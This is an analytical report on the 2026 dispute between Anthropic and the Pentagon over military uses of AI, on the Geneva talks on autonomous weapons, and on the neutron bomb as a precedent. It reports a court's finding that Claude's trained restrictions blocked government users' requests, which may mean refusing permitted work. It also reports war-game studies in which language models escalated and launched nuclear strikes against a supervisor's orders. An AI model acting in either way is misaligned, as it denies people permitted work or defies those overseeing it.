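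| Means of control | The contract alone | The contract, access only through the cloud, OpenAI's own safety filters and its security-cleared staff |

OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract is weaker on autonomous weapons. It forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, so it adds nothing if those rules allow a machine to choose a target. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which cloud-only access prevents. Cloud-only access is a real barrier, but a drone with a working data link might still take orders from a model in the cloud.

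Journalists were sceptical. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof that the limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about mass surveillance misleading at best. But the wording OpenAI added on 2 March does cover bought data, the example Amodei had used four days before. The Pentagon also confirmed that the agreement did not extend to its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it probably helped OpenAI get better terms on surveillance.

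The agreement also complicates the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned against depending on a supplier that could interfere with its own software. But OpenAI runs its model with its own filters, which it can update, and keeps its own engineers involved, so it has much more technical control than Anthropic had after handing its model over. The department may have cared less about control than about the principle that the military may do anything lawful, which OpenAI accepted. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

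### The court cases

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. It had to go to two courts, because the government had used two different laws to exclude it.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under the 2010 law, and Trump's and Hegseth's public orders | The exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
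| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin, in San Francisco, concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. The restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and the government threatened to label the company a supply chain risk only after the argument reached the newspapers. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She did not question the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another company.

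The judges in Washington saw the case as a contract dispute. In their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

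In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges held that the department had acted over a term it considered essential, not because Anthropic favours regulating AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Katsas's conclusion that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

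The majority's account of the refusals is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only on paper. Part of the reason is that Lin was describing the usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while Katsas was describing the habits that Anthropic trains into the model. A supplier cannot easily separate the two, and a department that wants a model to do anything lawful has reason to care about those habits.

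The ruling in Washington left the department free to remove Claude. In March the department had ordered its staff to do so within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

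Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November. In early December 2026, Anthropic remained shut out of the Pentagon's systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protected it from the ban in the rest of the government and from the contractor boycott.

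### What Anthropic's refusal changed

Anthropic never tried to stop working for the military. It continued to supply tools for analysis, planning and cyber operations, and it offered to keep providing Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon could replace it. There is no public evidence that the department planned to use Claude in a particular autonomous weapon or surveillance programme, and officials denied that it did. So the refusal probably did not prevent any such programme, but it moved classified work towards OpenAI, Google and xAI.

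It also made the Pentagon's terms stricter. Michael said that haggling with Anthropic over exceptions led him to demand that every AI company allow all lawful uses. He might have made that demand anyway, since Hegseth's January strategy was hostile to ethical limits in general.

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers asked what the label meant for them. The physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative had risked little more than a grant. Still, the government did not cut ties completely. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

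### Calls to the AI research field

Machine-learning researchers have also argued about what their profession as a whole should do. In 2024, Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman, Shayne Longpre and Kanaka Rajan presented *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. They argued that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, even if the machines never harm a civilian. They also argued that small conflicts between major powers would become more likely and that some would grow.

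Their second argument appealed to researchers' self-interest. If autonomous weapons became valuable enough, governments might restrict the publication of AI research, as they had with nuclear physics. The researchers wanted regulation, and more openness and caution from the people building the weapons, but did not ask their colleagues to boycott military work. In a 2025 follow-up, Simmons-Edler, Badman, Rajan and two co-authors argued that AI researchers should help write and maintain the rules, because general policy statements cannot address how particular models fail.

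In 2026, thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the Anthropic case in San Francisco, arguing that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how the technology could go wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in Washington, supporting a competitor while their own companies accepted the Pentagon's terms.

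## What governments have agreed about autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them as to any weapon. In September 2026 the countries discussing them in Geneva agreed on a description of them and some general principles. In November most of those countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia and the United States resisted, and the talks will continue for two more years. The limits Anthropic set for itself go further than any international rule the US government has accepted.

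### How the Geneva talks work

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified, among them the United States, Russia and China. The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also attend the talks, but only member states decide.

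Decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out that any deal was therefore likely to rest on a low common denominator. The argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, defended the convention on roughly these grounds at a meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia, which would lose its veto in most other forums, told the same meeting that taking the issue elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

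In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument". The members did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years. In den Bosch wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it as the delegations argued.

### What the draft would prohibit and regulate

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) dates from December 2025, less than nine months before the group finished its work. The text covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand, for instance by setting it to look for tanks.

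The draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It would also ban attacks on civilians and the use of a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. States would refrain from making, buying, storing or transferring the unlawful kinds, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

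Most of this repeats existing law, which already forbids anyone to attack civilians or to use indiscriminate weapons. A government that opposes new rules could accept nearly all of it. The newer part of the draft concerns human control. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and recommends several ways to achieve it:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess whether an attack would be legal.
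- The users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes.
- Someone can switch the weapon off in time, or it disables itself.
- The weapon operates only inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Read literally, the last measure would rule out using autonomous weapons against soldiers. But the draft only says that states "should" take these steps, and the phrase "context-appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. A navy could argue that very little human control is appropriate when several missiles are seconds away.

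The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". The report kept a description of autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the report left out important paragraphs, so some measures in the December draft may not have survived. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.

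Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal standards. Türkiye also told the United Nations that control and human judgement did not mean constant direct control over a weapon, and that the experts' work should not become the basis of a treaty.

### The appeal of August 2026

As the experts prepared for their final session, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the appeal with the warning "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They first appealed together in October 2023, asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

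Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict all others. Guterres has asked for the same general approach.

The draft's ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects partly covers the ICRC's first prohibition. The second prohibition, on targeting people, would change much more, and its only counterpart in the draft is the recommendation about military objects. The ICRC argues that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. It also doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. The line between targeting objects and targeting people is not entirely clear, because an object such as a tank may have a crew who can surrender.

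### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they show how opinion has moved. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is its third resolution on the subject, and its disarmament committee passed a fourth in October 2026.

| Date | Vote in | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
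| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Open consultations in 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | That the Geneva talks finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 29 October 2026 | Disarmament committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the Geneva talks "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

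Support for the resolutions hardly changed after 2024, although their requests became more demanding. The biggest change was that the United States, which had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, voted against the two that followed. In October 2026, only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined it in voting against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

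*Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, published by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, lists China, India, Israel and Türkiye among the countries that abstained in 2024, along with Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. The last six have particular reason to fear a Russian attack and may not want to rule out weapons that could help them resist one.

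States could vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty, because "an instrument" can be voluntary. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, far fewer than voted for the resolutions.

The United States and Russia have also opposed milder measures. Both voted against a separate resolution on military AI, which the UN General Assembly passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, according to the United Nations. The resolution's main practical effect was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva.

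### What the November conference decided

The convention's members hold a review conference about every five years. At the seventh, in Geneva from 16 November 2026, they had to decide what would follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a protocol by 2028.

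*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of its details come from corridor conversations, but the outcome it describes matches the news reports. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a binding protocol early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegations had proposed alternatives to every important word.

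During Friday night the treaty's supporters made repeated concessions. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". At about 2:00 a.m. the text still included the word "negotiate". Russia reportedly objected to that word and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 both were gone.

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is over, and any member will be able to block it then. Russia's role in the final hours is better documented than that of the United States, which argued at the conference for voluntary norms.

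Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". It is a step forward in that the new mandate is for an instrument, while the earlier one was only for the elements of an instrument. But the new mandate no longer guarantees that the instrument will prohibit anything. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

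Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the convention. Governments that had given up on the convention negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way. The United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties and are not bound by them, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way.

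### National positions

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty. In 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. The main rule on autonomous weapons for US forces is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon cites the January 2023 version.

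The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces receive them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

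Russia told the September meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have advantages under the laws of war. The treaty's supporters do not entirely deny this, since the 2025 resolution recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

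China's position is less clear. It welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, without saying whether it wanted a treaty. Since 2018 it has said in the Geneva talks that it favours a ban, but it has narrowly defined the weapons to be banned as those that are lethal, indiscriminate, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on it and keep building most other autonomous weapons.

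Austria has been one of the most active supporters of a treaty. It told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control and that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Britain took a middle position, praising the experts' report and asking for a mandate that could "command broad support". Most of today's proposals come from countries that are not leading developers of the weapons, much as the Soviet draft treaty on neutron weapons came from a country that hardly needed them.

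### Weapons that select their own targets

For decades, some weapons have chosen their own targets in narrow circumstances. Automatic guns on warships fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then destroys itself in the attack. The dispute is mainly about weapons that would search for vehicles or people over a wide area.

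Most attack drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. Jamming often cuts the pilot's connection in the last seconds of a flight, so both sides use drones that can keep following a target after the pilot has picked it. These drones are widespread and well documented, but under most definitions they are not autonomous weapons, because a person selected the target.

There is less evidence of drones that find and choose targets themselves. In 2023 Saker, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that its drones had carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. Neither claim is conclusive, because Saker had an interest in promoting its drones and the agency had an interest in accusing Russia. Both are consistent with what activists told ABC News in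 November 2026, that armed drones had struck targets independently in "select instances" but that nobody had introduced them widely. The activists' caution is more believable because campaigners have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread.

The best-known case outside Ukraine is just as uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and described the weapon as able to attack without a connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were operating this way at the time or that they killed anyone. The manufacturer said that a human operator chooses the targets.

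Loose use of the term "autonomous weapons" adds to the confusion. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African wars, but many of the drones in those wars have pilots. Campaigners sometimes also count AI that suggests targets to people, such as Project Maven. That software does not attack anything, though an officer who approves its suggestions in a few seconds may be exercising little judgement.

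Better reporting would only partly clear this up. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the truck, and the same drone may be able to work either way. Outsiders would usually need the drone's records, or the testimony of the people who launched it, to know which one picked the target.

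## Does the neutron bomb say anything about autonomous weapons?

Some writers cite the neutron bomb as proof that states can hold back from a weapon without a treaty, and others point to the longer list of technologies that nobody built. Sceptics reply that AI is too useful and too widely available for either precedent to help. A few people doubt that restraint is a good idea, since a more precise weapon might kill fewer civilians, as Samuel Cohen said of his neutron bomb.

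The neutron bomb is a poor example of mutual restraint. The United States built it even though it was easier to give up than autonomous weapons are. We can learn more from it about how people argue over new weapons, especially how they defend them as precise.

### Restraint without a treaty

Paul Scharre has cited the neutron bomb since at least 2017, when he wrote in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that militaries had refrained from using it though no formal treaty required them to. In 2023, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, repeated the claim and described a tacit understanding between the superpowers.

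They do not think restraint comes easily. They quote James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991 and concluded, "Unilateral restraint is rare." When one side broke a rule, the other nearly always did too. They think a treaty's legal force matters little. Countries broke binding treaties in the First World War, but an informal agreement has limited the export of some missiles. Armies hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. If that is right, rival armies could hold back from some autonomous weapons even if the Geneva talks fail.

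Scharre and Lamberth give a better example of restraint than the neutron bomb. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet, made for cutting wood, because of reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier caught with one. No treaty required this, but Germany gave up very little, because a soldier can fight just as well with a plain bayonet. Scharre and Lamberth's other example, anti-satellite weapons, had real military value. Both superpowers demonstrated them and cancelled their programmes in the 1980s, though several countries have since destroyed satellites in tests.

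The neutron bomb fits the theory badly. The United States had little reason to fear Soviet neutron warheads, and the evidence of a tacit bargain is thin. American warheads stayed at home because they were useful only on allied soil, and allied governments could refuse to host them. Few autonomous weapons require another government's permission in this way. Ukraine launches drones from its own territory, and a navy can mount an automatic gun on its own ships. The closest modern equivalent would be a government that refused to let a foreign army station autonomous weapons in its country.

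Soviet records could settle whether the restraint was mutual. Scharre would have an example of mutual restraint if papers from 1978 to 1985 linked Soviet decisions about neutron warheads to what Carter and Reagan did, but he should drop it if they showed only a lack of interest. The most persuasive evidence about autonomous weapons would be a war in which both sides had working ones, would have gained by using them, and did not.

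### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or dropped, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The neutron bomb is not on the list. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered. Edward Teller, who had urged Livermore to work on the neutron bomb, also had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

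Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments abandon technologies, because weapons that were never built get little attention. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He found that the motives were mixed and included cost and bureaucratic infighting, though in a few cases governments seem to have been genuinely worried about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion. People can also wrongly remember a weapon as abandoned, as many do with the neutron bomb, which American factories made for about five years.

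Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. In his view, a technology was easier to give up if it took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work and the public disliked it. AI mostly lacks these features. Maas was writing about advanced AI in general, but his description fits autonomous weapons too. A drone manufacturer can sell automatic navigation, then automatic tracking, and make money at each step long before its drones choose their own targets.

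In 1977 the neutron bomb had two of Maas's three advantages. The American government controlled the work, and the weapon repelled many people. It lacked the third because Livermore had tested a neutron device fifteen years earlier, so the long and uncertain part of the development was over. If those two advantages did not prevent production, it is hard to be hopeful about autonomous weapons, which have fewer.

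The research group AI Impacts looked for lessons in three technologies that people held back from despite large potential benefits. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it.

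Scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is young. Geoengineering research was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Such influence is encouraging for anyone who wants AI researchers to set limits, but the post also gives two reasons for doubt, that AI is no longer young and that many people have already built careers on it.

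None of the three cases is a weapon. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group's wider list, mentions weapons such as land mines only as plausible cases that it has not investigated. The lack of weapons matters because the post's biggest reason to doubt the case studies is that it is often unclear who would have profited from the technologies. An army that buys a better drone gets most of the benefit itself, while an oil company that paid to cool the planet would have shared the benefit with everyone.

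Scientists can also use their early influence to promote a weapon. Cohen and Livermore kept the neutron bomb alive for years while officials showed little interest. Physicists who tried to slow the atomic bomb had less success. Hatz's (2025) review of research on nuclear history and AI, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Grace's finding that Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best when he tried to persuade physicists to keep their work on fission secret.

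Maas and AI Impacts both looked for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how common it is. To find out, someone would need to list every new weapon that governments seriously considered in, say, the 1950s, and learn which ones they built and why they dropped the others. If moral objections stopped many weapons that would have worked, we would have much more reason to hope for restraint in military AI.

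### Nuclear history and AI

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, though a common objection is that nothing about nuclear weapons carries over to AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that Elon Musk had called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in February 2025 the American energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

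Critics object to these comparisons for several reasons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI a general-purpose technology and argues that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling who gets it and draws too much attention to weapons and too little to the economy. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that nuclear history has nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

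Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear arms control as their main model but accept three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Governments led nuclear weapons development, while companies lead AI development. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities, while AI is digital. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, but AI may change substantially during a single negotiation.

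Hatz defends the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, while others use the history as a warning, in which case a difference between the technologies can be the lesson. The neutron bomb is most useful in this second way, because the reasons it was easier to control than a drone are worth knowing even if nobody can copy what governments did in 1978.

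Most of the critics object to comparing nuclear weapons with AI as a whole. Comparing a neutron warhead with an autonomous drone is much narrower, so the objection that AI is general-purpose has less force against it. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that a pledge of "no AI" in war would be as hopeless as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialisation" would have been, but that governments did agree rules on exploding bullets and poison gas.

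A more serious problem is that so many people can make autonomous weapons, whereas no group of amateurs could have built a neutron bomb. In a 2015 debate, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, the Brazilian contributor, Paulo Santos, wrote that any laboratory working on intelligent robots could, within weeks, build a machine that tracked and fired on anything that moved. He admitted that it would get stuck at the first stairway, but drones do not have that difficulty.

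The strongest reason to doubt that the precedent applies to autonomous weapons is that armies already know some of them work. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires on its own, since 1980. No army ever fired a neutron bomb in war, so its supporters had to rely on computer models. Weapons that search a wide area for people or vehicles have a much shorter and less clear record than Phalanx. Combat data could show how much an army would lose by giving them up. If they hit no more targets under heavy jamming than piloted drones do, armies would lose little from a ban, and those who doubt the precedent would lose their best argument.

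### The argument from precision

Cohen thought that a government that could build a more discriminate weapon had a moral reason to do so. Supporters of autonomous weapons say much the same. In the *Bulletin* debate, the Indian contributor, Monika Chansoria, argued that such weapons might one day protect civilians from terrorists who hide among them. She accepted that no existing weapon could do this, and favoured regulation over a ban.

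*In Defence of Combat Robots*, a 2018 Quillette article, makes the case more strongly. It argues that soldiers panic, lose their tempers and make mistakes, and that they are not improving, while technology improves every week. Its best example is Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which human-controlled weapons shot down, killing hundreds of people. The writer claims that a modern autonomous system could have identified the airliner as civilian in 50 milliseconds by sending an electronic query.

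MH17 supports better identification equipment more than autonomy. A crew that could see the answer to the same query might have held its fire, and the decision would still have been theirs. The argument for taking people out of the decision depends on cases in which they had good information and still attacked the wrong target. There are surely many such cases, but MH17 is not clearly one of them.

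Santos replied that people could have made the same general argument about most new weapons, from gunpowder to the "surgical strikes" of the 1991 Gulf War. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the claims were false. Guided bombs presumably did spare civilians compared with the carpet bombing of earlier wars. The American contributor gave a better answer, which was that a guided bomb hits a point that a person has picked, whereas an autonomous weapon also picks the target, and accuracy does not help if it picks badly. The writer quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that "combatant" is "not a visual category". AI has become far better at recognising objects since 2015, but a machine that recognises a rifle still has to work out whether the man holding it is a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier about to surrender.

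The dispute over the neutron bomb suggests two further questions about autonomous weapons. The first is what they would replace, since the verdict on Cohen's warhead depended on what it replaced. An autonomous drone may compare well with an artillery barrage but badly with a drone whose pilot can watch a house for ten minutes before deciding whether to strike. The second question, also raised in 1977, is whether armies would use the new weapon more often, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians per attack can still kill more in total. Quillette's writer concedes that commanders might send autonomous weapons deeper into enemy territory, which would put more civilians at risk.

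Armies can test the corresponding claim about autonomous weapons because drones record what they do, whereas nobody could test Cohen's claim without a nuclear war. A test would have to compare the number of attacks and the civilians killed per attack for autonomous and piloted drones in the same war. Someone other than the manufacturer or the army would also need access to the records.

### Scoring the two weapons

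Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Whether they want it depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people think it is. Making it work requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, armies that can obey the rule, and some way for rivals to check that the others are complying. It also helps if few countries have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth do not score the neutron bomb on each of these criteria, but its history makes it possible to do so.

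| Criterion | Neutron bomb, 1978 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Disputed; NATO already had nuclear warheads and antitank missiles | High against incoming missiles; unproven for weapons that search wide areas |
| Perceived horror | High, because of death by radiation and the slogan about property | Mixed; many people object to machines choosing whom to kill, but the wounds are familiar |
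| Clarity of the line | Fairly clear, since the dispute concerned two particular warheads | Poor, because governments disagree about how much human control is enough |
| Ability to comply | Easy, because one president controlled production in peacetime | Hard, because units in combat would have to obey |
| Ability to verify | Poor, though Americans debated their own programme openly | Very poor, because the difference may lie in software |
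| Number of states needed | Two at first, with France and China following | Many, and armed groups can build simple versions |

By these criteria, the neutron bomb was a good candidate for restraint in 1978, because many people found it repellent and two governments could have settled most of the matter between them. The United States still started making it in 1981.

The most likely explanation is that judgments of military value depend on who makes them and when. Carter and Reagan considered the same warhead, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan between their decisions, and Reagan had always liked the weapon more. Opinions of autonomous weapons could change even faster, because every army would see how useful they are in combat after a single war in which they performed well. Nobody learned this about the neutron bomb, which was never used in war.

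The two weapons are most alike in the horror they provoke, though the neutron bomb still provokes more. Scharre and Lamberth draw on the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that governments rarely ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals already know how to treat. Radiation sickness was not such a wound, whereas drones usually kill with ordinary explosives. People's objections also depend on the circumstances. The Quillette article cites a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if they would protect American troops.

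Scharre and Lamberth count the danger of starting or widening a war as part of a weapon's horror. Opponents of the neutron bomb could only speculate about this danger, but researchers have begun to test for it in AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These experiments tested models that make strategy, so they do not directly show how a drone that selects targets would affect the risk of war.

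The biggest obstacle to restraint on autonomous weapons is compliance. Carter could keep his own rule on the neutron bomb by not ordering some parts. An army whose drones keep losing radio contact has a strong reason to let them choose their own targets, so obeying a ban would put it at the greatest disadvantage when fighting was hardest. Early rules on submarines failed for this reason. They required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which left the submarine exposed to even lightly armed ships.

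A ban on the neutron bomb would also have been hard to verify, but inspectors can at least measure a warhead. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20, the missile NATO had feared in 1978. The SS-20 looked identical to the SS-25, a Soviet missile the treaty allowed, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Software gives off nothing comparable, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that a country could update it after the inspectors had left.

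One proposal is to regulate things that outsiders can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Such a ban would be much easier to check than a rule about software, but armies in Ukraine now depend on small drones and seem unlikely to agree to it. A narrow rule seems more realistic. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be similarly narrow, though armies would have to give up more than they did under the laser ban.

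Scoring a weapon is easy once the outcome is known. A fairer test of the criteria would be to score several kinds of autonomous weapon now and check in ten years which ones governments have restricted.

### What a ban leaves behind

Carter's deferral removed no warheads from Europe. The older shells and Lance warheads that the neutron versions would have replaced stayed there until after the Cold War. The deferral might have made a war in 1980 deadlier for German civilians, unless NATO's reluctance to fire the older warheads had kept the war from turning nuclear.

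A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave other weapons in use. Santos had signed the 2015 open letter that called for a ban, but when he reread it, he was troubled that it exempted cruise missiles and piloted drones. To him, the letter seemed to accept indiscriminate killing as long as people chose the targets. Scharre worried in The Cipher Brief that dictators and terrorists would ignore a ban, and that it could stop law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

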